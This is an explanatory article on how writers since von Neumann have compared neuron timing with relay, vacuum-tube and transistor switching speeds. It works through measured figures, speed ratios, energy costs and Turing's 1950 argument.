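# Comparisons of neuron speed with electronic switching speed, from von Neumann to the present

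## How neurons and electronic switches are timed

A nerve cell, or neuron, needs about a thousandth of a second to react to one signal and send another. The components of an electronic computer do something comparable in far less time. Since the 1940s, writers have divided the neuron's time by the component's to compare their speeds. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, concluded that a brain made of such slow parts must do many things at once. Later authors used much the same division to argue that a mind running on electronic hardware would think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

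Von Neumann classed both neurons and electronic components as switching elements, which turn input signals into an output signal using their own supply of energy. The speed ratio is then the time one neuron needs for one action, divided by the time one electronic element needs for one action. This ratio depends heavily on what counts as an action, because neurons and chips both handle a signal in several stages that take very different amounts of time.

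### One signal through a neuron

A neuron receives signals on its branching dendrites and sends them out along a single long fibre, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, usually a narrow gap that the signal crosses chemically. The pulse arriving at the gap releases a transmitter substance, which opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. The synaptic delay is the time from the pulse's arrival to the start of the receiving neuron's response. In mammals at body temperature, it is between 150 and 500 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*. The delay can halve between 30 and 36 °C, so measurements on cool tissue make neurons look slower than they are at body temperature.

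One arriving signal is seldom enough to make a cell fire. It shifts the voltage across the membrane a little, and the shift then leaks away. Shifts that overlap in time add up, and the cell fires when the total passes a threshold. The membrane time constant is the time a shift takes to decay to about 37 percent of its starting size. *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy* reports average time constants of 27 to 33 milliseconds for cells in a deep layer of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Inputs can add up over roughly this period, but a strong burst of simultaneous input can make a cell fire much sooner.

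The cell then sends a spike, a brief voltage pulse of nearly constant size. Some of the best human figures come from Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*. They recorded from 92 "fast-spiking" neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, most of them with epilepsy. The spikes were 0.27 milliseconds wide on average. To find the maximum firing rate, the experimenters injected larger and larger currents, half a second at a time, until the spikes shrank below a set height. The cells averaged 338 spikes per second over the half-second. The momentary rate, calculated from each cell's two closest spikes, averaged 453 per second, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 milliseconds. That gap is a reasonable estimate of the recovery time, the time after a pulse before a neuron can respond normally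 again, although it includes the spike itself. Momentary rates in individual cells ranged from 237 to 856 per second.

Fast-spiking cells make up roughly a third of the inhibitory interneurons (local cells that damp the activity of others), which are themselves a minority of cortical neurons. The average neuron in a waking cortex fires far less often, at around one spike per second, though estimates differ several-fold in either direction. A neuron that fires rarely can still react quickly.

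*Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* found an average of 1.4 milliseconds from a spike in one neuron to a spike in the next, at 36 °C. This includes the travel of the pulse, the synaptic delay and the summing of inputs. The average comes from pairs of cells with detectable coupling, so weaker connections may well take longer.

The last stage, travel along the axon, varies the most. Conduction speed depends on the fibre's thickness and on whether it has a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that axon diameters differ by a factor of more than 100 across the mammalian nervous system. In myelinated fibres, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. Thin cortical axons without myelin carry signals at about 0.2 metres per second, a figure that *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*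 compares with its own results in mice. The thickest fibres in the limbs and spinal cord reach about 100 metres per second.

Long-distance connections in the human brain conduct at speeds much nearer the bottom of that range than the top. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) studied 74 people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain before epilepsy surgery. The team stimulated one spot with a short pulse and timed the first response at another. In adults the response typically peaked after 20 to 30 milliseconds, which gives speeds of 3 to 6 metres per second on the long fibres between regions and 2 to 3 on the short ones between neighbouring folds. Children's long fibres conducted at about half the adult speed. Because the team timed the peak of the response, these figures include delays in the synapses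 at the far end, so the axons alone must be somewhat faster. Speeds also vary considerably around the average. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found mainly slow connections and a few very fast ones in four fibre bundles of 17 patients.

### One signal through a chip

Three kinds of electronic switch appear in the comparisons. In a relay, an electromagnet pulls a metal contact open or shut, so the relay's speed depends on how fast the contact can move. In a vacuum tube, a small voltage on a wire grid controls a stream of electrons through an evacuated bulb. A transistor does the same job inside a solid piece of semiconductor, and a modern chip holds billions of them.

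A transistor's switching time is essentially the time needed to move some electric charge. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), an industry forecast, gives the usual measure, the intrinsic delay CV/I, which is the charge to be moved (capacitance C times voltage V) divided by the current (I). *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) fitted a computer model to laboratory transistors and obtained delays of 1.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for one made of molybdenum disulfide and 0.15 picoseconds for one made from a carbon nanotube. Both figures are simulated best cases that leave out the stray resistance and capacitance of a real circuit.

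Computation needs logic gates, small groups of transistors that combine inputs into an output. A single gate is too fast to time conveniently, so engineers join an odd number of inverting gates in a ring. Each gate flips its input, the signal comes back reversed, and the ring oscillates for as long as it has power. The formula, as in *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip* (2026), is

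f = 1 / (2 × N × T)

where f is the frequency, N the number of gates and T the delay of each. The 2 is there because a full cycle takes two trips round the ring, one for each direction of the flip. A ring of 101 gates that oscillates a billion times per second therefore has a gate delay of about 5 picoseconds.

A gate's delay depends on how much circuitry it drives, and the usual benchmark is the delay of an inverter driving four copies of itself. In *COMPOSE*, Juneja, Harish and Ranjan (2026) give this delay as 10.9 picoseconds in a 40-nanometre manufacturing process and 3.24 picoseconds in a newer 12-nanometre process.

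Nearly all processors have a clock, and their circuits store results at each tick. The time between ticks must be long enough for signals to travel the slowest path through gates and wires. The 12-nanometre chip that Juneja and colleagues analysed runs at 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion ticks per second, so its ticks are 1,000 picoseconds apart, about 300 of those inverter delays. Designers seeking higher speeds allow far fewer delays between ticks, and IBM's Power6 processor had only 13. As of December 2026, the top speed of AMD's desktop processors has been 5.7 GHz since 2022, with about 175 picoseconds between ticks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, whose 6 GHz figure comes from a leak.

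That long plateau matters when extrapolating a speed ratio into the future. For decades, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks with no increase in power per unit of chip area. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes how this ended when leakage currents and minimum voltages did not shrink along with the transistors, and heat became the limit at around 4 GHz. Intel cancelled two processors in 2004, and manufacturers turned to putting several processing cores on one chip. Wires now limit speed too. In the roadmap's model of a modern circuit, wire resistance usually causes the largest part of the delay, so a stronger transistor alone does little to reduce it. The roadmap forecast clock rates of 3.1 GHz in 2020, 3.5 GHz in 2025 and 2.9 GHz in 2034, at normal operating voltage. A carbon nanotube that switches in 0.15 picoseconds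 would not by itself produce a processor with a clock cycle anywhere near that short.

Memory access adds further delay. Even on the small chip that Juneja and colleagues studied, reading or writing the memory beside the processing units typically takes two ticks. Reaching main memory, which is on separate chips, takes around 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on an ordinary computer, or more than 500 ticks at 5.7 GHz. Engineers call this problem the "memory wall". *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that it arises because memory and wiring have not improved as much as logic has. Processors reduce the delay by keeping recently used data in small, fast memories nearby, but the full delay still applies whenever the data they need are not there.

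### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Suppose the job is to add 1,000 numbers. One adder can take them in order, adding each to a running total, and this needs 999 additions, each of which depends on the one before. Alternatively, 500 adders can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on:

1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

The rearranged sum still takes 999 additions, but it now needs 10 rounds instead of 999. The number of steps that must follow one another is called the serial depth (von Neumann's "logical depth").

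If the tree uses slow adders that take 1 millisecond per addition, and the running total uses a fast adder that takes 10 microseconds, the tree finishes in 10 milliseconds and the running total in 9.99 milliseconds. The two methods take almost the same time, even though the single adder is a hundred times faster than each adder in the tree. Latency, the time from the start of a task to its result, depends on serial depth as much as on the speed of the parts.

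Throughput is the total work done per second across all tasks. If the tree has 999 adders, one for every addition, a new list can enter each millisecond while earlier lists are still moving through the later rounds. Each list still takes 10 milliseconds, but the tree now completes 1,000 sums per second, compared with about 100 for the single fast adder. Adding hardware can raise throughput almost without limit, but it doesn't reduce latency once the serial depth is at its minimum.

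Some tasks cannot be rearranged to run in parallel. One of the test programs that Juneja and colleagues used follows a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next, so even with extra processors, a chip must read the ninth item before it can find the tenth. Such a task can be sped up only by shortening its steps. Their design does this by packing several quick operations into one tick. In their worked example, a chain of operations that had taken six ticks takes three at the same clock rate, so clock rate alone does not determine how long a chip will take, even on a strictly serial task.

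### Choosing the two sides of a ratio

The table shows six neuron times divided by three electronic times: the 3.24-picosecond gate delay, one clock cycle at 5.7 GHz, and a 100-nanosecond main-memory access.

| Neuron's side | Time | Divided by gate delay | Divided by clock tick | Divided by memory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic delay | 0.15–0.5 ms | 46–150 million | 0.9–2.9 million | 1,500–5,000 |
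| Spike to next neuron's spike | 1.4 ms | 430 million | 8 million | 14,000 |
| Shortest gap between spikes | 2.2 ms | 680 million | 13 million | 22,000 |
| Membrane time constant | 10–33 ms | 3–10 billion | 57–190 million | 100,000–330,000 |
| Delay between brain regions | 20–30 ms | 6–9 billion | 110–170 million | 200,000–300,000 |
| Average gap at 1 spike per second | 1,000 ms | 310 billion | 5.7 billion | 10 million |

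The neuron's side alone varies by a factor of more than 100 between the synaptic delay and the time constant, and by several thousand if the average firing rate counts as a speed. Across the table, the ratio ranges from 1,500 to 310 billion. Comparing gate delay with spike-to-spike time is more sensible than some of the other pairings, because both measure how long a signal takes to get through one element. The bottom row is hard to defend in any column, because it compares how often a neuron actually fires with how fast a circuit can run.

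Neurons and electronics can also be compared by conduction speed. A signal in a copper cable travels about 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, roughly 30 million times as fast as a signal in a brain fibre that conducts at 5 metres per second.

The two sides of a comparison can easily end up measuring different things, as in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018) by the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo. Luo took 1,000 operations per second as the brain's limit, since the highest firing rate is about 1,000 spikes per second and the fastest synaptic transmission takes about a millisecond. He compared this with a personal computer's 10 billion additions per second and got a ratio of 10 million. The neural figure is a ceiling for a single cell, while the computer's figure is the throughput of an entire machine. The ceiling is generous compared with the 453 per second that Wang and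 colleagues measured in human cortex, although Luo also allows for faster exceptions, such as cells with direct electrical synapses. No personal computer had a 10 GHz clock, so the 10 billion already includes several additions going on at once. The ratio is therefore less reliable than it looks, but Luo's main point, that the brain makes up for slow parts by working in parallel, still holds.

Neurons and transistors also differ in how much they do in one action. Luo puts the average mammalian neuron at about 1,000 inputs, while a transistor has three terminals. To imitate just the summing part of one neuron's step, a chip has to add 1,000 numbers. At 5.7 GHz and one addition per tick, a single adder takes about 175 nanoseconds, which is 8,000 times faster than the neuron's 1.4 milliseconds. A tree of 500 adders takes under 2 nanoseconds, which is 800,000 times faster. Both estimates leave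 out the time to fetch the numbers from memory. A neuron largely avoids this delay because its connection strengths are stored in the synapses where the signals arrive.

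## First comparisons with relays and vacuum tubes, 1945 to 1950

Von Neumann first compared the speeds of neurons and vacuum tubes while designing a computer. In 1944, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering had not yet finished ENIAC, an electronic calculator with about 20,000 tubes, but they were already planning a successor, EDVAC, which would hold its program in memory. Von Neumann joined them as a consultant. *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945) set out the new machine's logic. Herman Goldstine, who ran the project for the Army, sent copies around the United States and Britain without telling von Neumann, and later designers used the draft as a primer. Von Neumann alone wrote the text, but several members of the Moore School staff maintained that its ideas belonged to the whole group.

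### An idealised neuron

Von Neumann wanted to describe the machine without tying it to one kind of component, so he wrote about switching elements in general, which he called "elements". Each element has at least two distinct states and its own energy supply, which lets one incoming stimulus set off several others of equal strength. He counted the neurons of higher animals as elements, alongside relays and vacuum tubes.

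Von Neumann took his model of the neuron from a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, the only work his 1945 report cites. Their neuron either fires or stays silent. Some neurons fire after one excitatory pulse, while others need two or three at once. A pulse on an inhibitory connection prevents firing, whatever else arrives. With two inputs, a neuron that needs two pulses therefore fires for "A and B", and one that needs a single pulse fires for "A or B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can define completely in a finite number of words.

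Von Neumann explicitly simplified the neuron, leaving out complications such as the summing of inputs over time and the after-effects of earlier pulses. The only timing property left is the delay before the neuron responds. He called this the synaptic delay, but he measured it from the arrival of a stimulus to the sending of the neuron's own pulse, so the term covers more than the crossing of the synapse.

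Von Neumann put the delay between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's at about a millisecond, close to the average of 1.4 milliseconds in modern recordings. Engineers had found tube circuits reliable at reaction times as short as a microsecond, while practical telegraph relays took 10 milliseconds or more. Tubes were thus about 1,000 times faster than neurons, and neurons about 10 times faster than relays. At this point he only called the comparison interesting before moving on to arithmetic.

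### Why fast tubes could work one step at a time

Von Neumann based EDVAC's method of calculation on the speed of its elements. Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits, or about eight decimal digits, takes 27 × 27 = 729 steps, because every digit of one must be combined with every digit of the other. He roughly doubled this to allow for collecting the results, and settled on 1,000 to 1,500 steps per multiplication. The table shows how long those steps take when done one after another. The middle row applies his arithmetic to his figure for neurons.

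| Switching element | Time per step | One multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | 10 milliseconds | 10–15 seconds |
| Neuron | 1 millisecond | 1–1.5 seconds |
| Vacuum tube | 1 microsecond | 1–1.5 milliseconds |

A relay machine working this way would have been no faster than a good desk calculator, which took about 10 seconds. Designers of relay machines therefore made them do many steps at once. With a tree of adders, for example, a machine can sum the 27 partial products in five rounds. Von Neumann credited this scheme to Howard Aiken, who built computers at Harvard. Halving the time takes about twice the equipment.

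For tubes, von Neumann recommended the opposite approach, in which the machine would never do two things at once if that required many more elements. Multiplying in a millisecond was already so fast that he worried about how the people handling input and output would keep up. Extra tubes might even slow the machine down, because a larger assembly needs wider tolerances and therefore longer reaction times. He argued that faster tubes strengthened the case for working one step at a time.

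The same reasoning suggests that a machine made of slow elements should work in parallel, and von Neumann concluded this about the brain in his 1958 book. But neuron speed alone explains little about how fast people calculate. Most people need minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, while a network of neurons as fast as von Neumann assumed, wired as a multiplier, would finish in about a second even without working in parallel.

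### Recovery time in the 1948 lecture

Three years later von Neumann chose a different neural time, and the ratio grew. On 20 September 1948, at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, he read the lecture that appeared in print in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A nerve cell responds in perhaps 1/2000 of a second, he said, but "what really matters" is the time from stimulation to complete recovery. He put this at 1/200 of a second at best. Tubes could run much faster in other equipment, but in computers their limit was around a million actions per second. This gives

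5 milliseconds ÷ 1 microsecond = 5,000

If von Neumann had used the response time of 0.5 milliseconds, the ratio would have been only 500. The appropriate figure depends on the task. When a signal passes once along a chain of neurons, its latency depends on how quickly each cell responds, not on how quickly it recovers. Recovery time limits how often the same cell can act, and so limits throughput. Von Neumann's comparison was consistent, since the tube's microsecond was also the interval between repeated actions.

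He then cut the ratio to 2,000 because engineers almost never ran tubes at a full duty cycle. A tube that could act a million times per second was idle part of the time. The reduction amounts to assuming that tubes were active about 40 percent of the time. He made no similar allowance for neurons, although they are idle far more of the time than tubes.

Later in the lecture he said that recovery time varies with the strength of the stimulus. A nerve that reports pressure might fire every 8 milliseconds under high pressure and every 14 milliseconds under lower pressure, or 125 and 71 times per second. The nerve conveys pressure by its firing rate, which is a slow way to send a number. Distinguishing a million levels would take up to a million pulses by counting, but only 20 binary digits. At 200 pulses per second, a million pulses take 83 minutes and 20 binary digits take a tenth of a second.

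Von Neumann thought that nerves might send numbers by counting pulses because losing one pulse in a million hardly changes the total, while losing one binary digit can ruin it. But counting is slow. At 200 pulses a second, a single fibre would need up to half a second to send a value with only a hundred possible levels, unless several fibres shared the message. A neuron's pulse and a tube's pulse therefore don't carry the same amount of information, and a ratio of pulse times understates how much faster a tube circuit can send an exact number.

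### McCulloch's ranking

McCulloch (1949) gave a more detailed comparison in *The brain computing machine*, an article for engineers in the June 1949 issue of *Electrical Engineering*. Its references include von Neumann's Hixon lecture. McCulloch ranked nerve cells as faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes. A thyratron is a gas-filled tube that a small voltage can switch on but not off. It stays on until the current through it stops, and the gas then needs time to recover.

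According to McCulloch, a pulse takes about a tenth of a millisecond to rise, and the receiving cell starts its own pulse about half a millisecond after the incoming pulses arrive. He thought several pulses usually have to arrive within one or two tenths of a millisecond of each other to trigger the cell. That window is very short by modern standards, since cells with membrane time constants of around 30 milliseconds can add up inputs that arrive much further apart. His conduction speeds are closer to modern values. He gave 150 yards per second (about 140 metres per second) for the thickest fibres and one foot per second (about 0.3 metres per second) for the thinnest.

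McCulloch and von Neumann seem to disagree about recovery. McCulloch thought a cell could send another pulse after "several tenths of a millisecond", about a tenth of von Neumann's 5 milliseconds. But he added that a cell cannot do this often without fatigue, and that nerve cells sometimes send trains of 200 pulses per second. Those pulses are 5 milliseconds apart, so von Neumann's "at best" figure is the gap between pulses at a rate a cell can keep up, while McCulloch's is how soon a second pulse can follow the first. Wang and colleagues recorded fast-spiking human neurons whose shortest gap averaged 2.2 milliseconds, which is between the two figures. If 2.2 milliseconds replaces von Neumann's figure, the tube is 2,200 times faster, close to his reduced ratio, though for a different reason.

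McCulloch also put the average firing rate, which von Neumann had left out, at nearer 20 pulses per second, and estimated that nerve cells work at between a tenth and a hundredth of their maximum rate. If von Neumann had corrected for idle time in both tubes and neurons, he would have compared about 400,000 tube actions per second with 20 neural pulses, and the ratio would have risen to 20,000 instead of falling to 2,000. The original ratio of 5,000 is sounder because it leaves out both corrections, which measure how busy an element is rather than how fast it is.

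### What the speed cost

Von Neumann did not think that a tube's speed made it the better component. In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann estimated that a tube was about a billion times larger than a nerve cell and used about a billion times as much energy. It was somewhat more than 1,000 times faster, so he called it less efficient by a factor of around a million:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000

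To explain why neurons are so much smaller than vacuum tubes, von Neumann compared the parts where control takes place. In a tube, this is the gap of about a millimetre between the cathode, which emits electrons, and the grid. In a neuron, it is the membrane, which he took to be about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick. The controlling voltages also differed by a factor of about 1,000, tens of volts against tens of millivolts, so the electric field was about the same in both. A thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume, which matched his estimate of the size difference.

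The match was partly luck, because a nerve cell's membrane is less than 10 nanometres thick, over a hundred times thinner than von Neumann thought, and so the electric field across it is far stronger than the field in a tube. The difference in scale between whole machines was real, though. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts, but it could hold only 20 numbers of 10 digits each.

Von Neumann said that "the inferiority of our materials" kept engineers from building anything as small and as complicated as a nervous system. A tube needs pieces of metal held very close together with only a vacuum between them. If vibration brings two of them into contact, they can weld together and ruin the tube, whereas a damaged cell membrane usually repairs itself.

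Von Neumann returned to the subject in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks, who had worked with him at the Moore School, later reconstructed them from a poor transcript and published them in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), so the wording is partly Burks's own. Von Neumann calculated the energy that a neuron and a vacuum tube each use for a single action. He assumed that the brain uses 25 watts and has 10 billion neurons, each firing about 10 times per second, and that a typical tube uses 6 watts and acts 100,000 times per second.

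| | Calculation | Energy per action |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tube | 6 watts ÷ 100,000 per second | 6 × 10⁻⁵ joules |
| Neuron | 25 watts ÷ (10¹⁰ × 10 per second) | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules |
| Thermodynamic minimum | kT × ln 2, at about 300 kelvin | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |

In the last row, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and the result is the least energy that a choice between two alternatives must use. By this measure, the tube was about 200,000 times less efficient than the neuron, and the neuron used about 100 billion times the minimum. Von Neumann did not know why, but he suspected that reliability was part of the reason. He thought that "amplifying crystals", meaning transistors, might soon replace tubes, but predicted that even then computers would be about 10,000 times less efficient than the nervous system.

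McCulloch wrote that a tube computer with as many relays as a brain would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. At 6 watts each, 10 billion tubes would use 60 gigawatts, at least ten times what Niagara can supply. Time magazine reported him as saying this about only 10 million tubes, which would use 60 megawatts, far less than Niagara can supply. McCulloch also gave the brain's power consumption as 2.4 watts, but this must be a slip, because he calculated it from a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute, which is about 17 watts.

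He concluded that computer designers "would be glad to exchange their best relays for nerve cells", despite the loss of speed. Nerve cells were cheap and small and lasted a lifetime. A large one could also respond to particular combinations of up to a thousand incoming branches, whereas a tube would have needed many grids to do so. He saw the transistor as the most exciting parallel among the new devices.

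### Whole brains against whole machines

In Illinois, von Neumann also set the speed of the parts against their number. The brain had about a million times as many elements as a large computer, and each of the computer's elements was about 5,000 times faster. "Counting what can be done, hour by hour", he said, the nervous system was ahead by a factor of roughly 200:

1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200

This comparison of throughput assumes that every element in both systems is working as fast as it can. His figures for normal use also give a ratio of 200. Ten billion neurons firing 10 times per second perform 100 billion actions per second, and 5,000 tubes acting 100,000 times per second perform 500 million. The number of neurons was uncertain, and recent counts put it at about 86 billion, which would raise the ratio to more than 1,000.

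Von Neumann thought that the figure of 200 was too favorable to the machine. He argued that a system's abilities depend on the connections between its elements, and that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of elements. He also argued that some tasks need a minimum level of complexity, which no amount of speed can replace. The first argument is weak as stated, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The second is stronger in practice, since a machine that cannot store a problem cannot solve it at any speed. But a small, fast machine with enough memory can do the work of many slow elements by performing their operations one after another.

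The figure of 200 may also have favoured the brain too much, because many of the brain's elements may do the same work as their neighbours to guard against errors. Von Neumann thought that natural systems devote many components to reliability. McCulloch tried to measure this. He borrowed a unit of information from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* (1948) treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. The unit is one decision about whether a relay fires, made in the time the relay needs to act. By this measure, a slow element's decision counts as much as a fast one's, and enough slow elements can easily outperform a few fast ones.

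McCulloch counted 100 million light receptors in each eye and allowed each one decision per millisecond. The two eyes would take in at least 200 million decisions per millisecond, while he estimated that speech puts out about two. He attributed part of this hundred-millionfold loss to the clumsy link between nerve and muscle, and thought that the brain used the rest "to buy security". Each eye's 100 million receptors feed only about a million cells that send signals on to the brain, and these cells respond only when many of their inputs agree. Light receptors respond over tens of milliseconds, so one decision per millisecond is a high estimate, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact number. If the brain uses much of its throughput for checking, a machine with reliable parts could match its results with far fewer actions.

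The count also depends on treating a neuron as a switch. Von Neumann knew that a weak stimulus produces a graded response instead of a pulse. In 1948 he argued that relays and tubes are also continuous devices, and that what matters is how an element normally works within the larger system. By 1949 he had conceded that nerve cells "do not usually run as all-or-none organs", because their firing rate varies continuously with the stimulus. He still considered the all-or-none pulse very important. Counting pulses misses any computing the brain does with graded signals.

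### Turing's margin of safety

Alan Turing used a similar speed ratio to support a very different conclusion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

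Turing argued that any digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. A computer would therefore need those three things to play the imitation game well. In principle, the computer did not have to be electrical. Turing pointed out that the one Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century was entirely mechanical, though it would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester University computer, itself one of the slower machines of the time.

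Turing thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, since he believed that only a very small fraction of the brain's capacity serves the higher kinds of thinking. He thought it was "probably not necessary" to increase the speed of machines at all, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover "losses of speed arising in many ways". He did not specify these losses. They would include losses from inefficient programs, which people sometimes take to be what he meant.

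The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program per day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. If they worked every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, which is close to his estimate of the storage. He thought this was too slow, so he suggested building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

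Turing did not explain where his thousandfold figure came from, and his bibliography lists neither von Neumann nor McCulloch. The figure agrees with McCulloch's ranking and with the EDVAC report, but not with the ratios based on recovery time.

| Comparison | Neuron's side | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1945 | Response, 1 ms | 1,000 |
| Von Neumann, 1948 | Recovery, 5 ms | 5,000, reduced to 2,000 |
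| McCulloch, 1949 | General ranking | About 1,000 |
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Recovery, 5 ms | 5,000 |
| Turing, 1950 | Not stated | About 1,000 |

Turing's speed margin had to make up for computers having far fewer elements than the brain. An element 1,000 times faster than a neuron can stand in for at most 1,000 neurons by taking their parts in turn. A machine with 3,000 tubes, the size von Neumann expected of the next computers, could therefore replace at most about 3 million neurons, or 0.03 percent of the 10 billion he assumed. Turing's argument is consistent if the imitation game needs no more of the brain than that, but replacing that many neurons would leave no margin for other losses.

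### How the two conclusions have fared

Von Neumann judged the vacuum tube by its speed relative to the resources it used, and found the technology poor. Turing needed to know only whether machines were fast enough, and thought they already were. They also differed about how much the number of steps matters. Von Neumann complained that in formal logic it matters only whether a result takes a finite number of steps, whereas someone who builds a machine has to count them, because each step takes time and may go wrong. A fast computer might perform a trillion operations on one problem, while engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed once in a billion operations.

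Von Neumann's judgement of the materials was right about tubes, and he limited it to the technology of his day, but it failed as a forecast. In Illinois he said that engineers would not be able to shrink the spacings inside a tube by large factors, and he expected computers built with transistors to remain 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Transistors need no vacuum, and the delay of 3.24 picoseconds in a 12-nanometre chip is about 300,000 times shorter than his figure of one microsecond. A modern logic gate uses roughly a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) each time it switches, some 300,000 times less than his figure for a neuron. The chip now has the advantage in energy per action, and that advantage is about as large as the neuron's was.

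Much of that advantage disappears when a chip has to do the work of a whole neuron. Adding 1,000 small numbers takes tens of thousands of gate operations, so the chip may be only a few times more efficient, and fetching the numbers from memory can easily use more energy than adding them. McCulloch's point about the thousand inputs of a single cell is therefore more useful today than von Neumann's comparison of individual switches.

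Turing was right to expect that engineering would keep speed from being a lasting obstacle. He was wrong to think that the speeds of 1950 would probably be enough, at least for the methods that have since worked. A small language model, a program that learns to produce text from examples, may contain 10 billion adjustable numbers and perform about one multiplication with each of them for every word or part of a word. A machine that worked through the steps one at a time, at a microsecond per step as in the EDVAC report, would take about two weeks per word, even if each number had only 8 binary digits instead of 27. Training the model would take far longer.

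A better program might need far fewer steps, but a thousandfold margin is far too small for these programs. To produce 10 words per second, the machine would have to be more than 10 million times faster. Clock rates have risen a few thousandfold since 1950. The rest of the speedup has come from performing thousands of operations at once, which von Neumann advised against for vacuum-tube machines.

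## Von Neumann's The Computer and the Brain, 1958

Von Neumann made his last and fullest comparison of neurons with electronic components while he was dying. Early in 1955 Yale University invited him to give the annual Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956. He had just accepted a full-time post at the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington, so he asked to give one week of lectures instead of two, and wrote them mostly at night. In August 1955 doctors diagnosed bone cancer, and by January he was in a wheelchair. Yale shortened the lectures again and then offered to have someone else read them, but he could not finish the manuscript. He took it into hospital in April 1956, worked on it a little more, and died on 8 February 1957. Yale University Press published the fragment as *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958), and his widow, Klara, told its history in the preface.

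The first half of the book describes computers and the second half the nervous system. Von Neumann called the book a "somewhat systematized set of speculations" by a mathematician who was neither a neurologist nor a psychiatrist. Most of the figures are rough powers of ten, but he explained his choice of figures more fully than in the earlier lectures. He also said outright that a brain made of slow parts should work in parallel, which his 1945 report had only suggested.

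### Why he counted recovery time

By 1956, large computers used transistors as well as vacuum tubes. Von Neumann put the reaction time of both at 0.1 to 1 microsecond (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds).

Von Neumann gave two very different times for neurons. The synaptic delay, which he again measured up to the appearance of the receiving cell's own pulse, was a few ten-thousandths of a second. The cell is then fatigued, and ordinary stimuli must be about 15 milliseconds apart for each to produce a standard pulse. Transmission takes only one or two percent of that time, and the rest is recovery.

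He considered the longer time more significant "from the point of view of machine economy". Whoever builds a machine has to provide space and power for every component, and what a component gives in return depends on how often it can act. A cell that responds in 0.3 milliseconds and then needs nearly 15 to recover does no more work per second than one that spends the whole 15 milliseconds responding. Von Neumann applied the same rule to the electronic side, where his times also allow for complete recovery. The speed ratio is then

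15 milliseconds ÷ 1 microsecond = 15,000

15 milliseconds ÷ 0.1 microseconds = 150,000

which he rounded to between 10⁴ and 10⁵.

With a synaptic delay of 0.3 milliseconds in place of the recovery time, the ratio would be 300 to 3,000. The choice of neural time changes the ratio about fiftyfold, more than the choice between von Neumann's slowest and fastest electronic components does. The lower figures are somewhat too low because they compare a neuron's response time alone with a full electronic cycle. He wanted to know how much work a given quantity of components could do, so recovery time was the right choice.

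The 15-millisecond recovery time is harder to defend. It would limit a neuron to 67 pulses per second, yet later in the book von Neumann wrote that nerves usually signal at between 50 and 200. In his 1948 lecture he had put complete recovery at 5 milliseconds at best. A detail he added in 1958 resolves most of the conflict. About 5 milliseconds after a stimulus, a neuron can already fire again, but only if the new stimulus is much stronger than usual. Strong stimuli can therefore drive a nerve at 200 pulses per second, while weaker ones have to wait for fuller recovery. In effect, he had counted partial recovery in 1948 and full recovery in 1958, and this change alone tripled the speed ratio.

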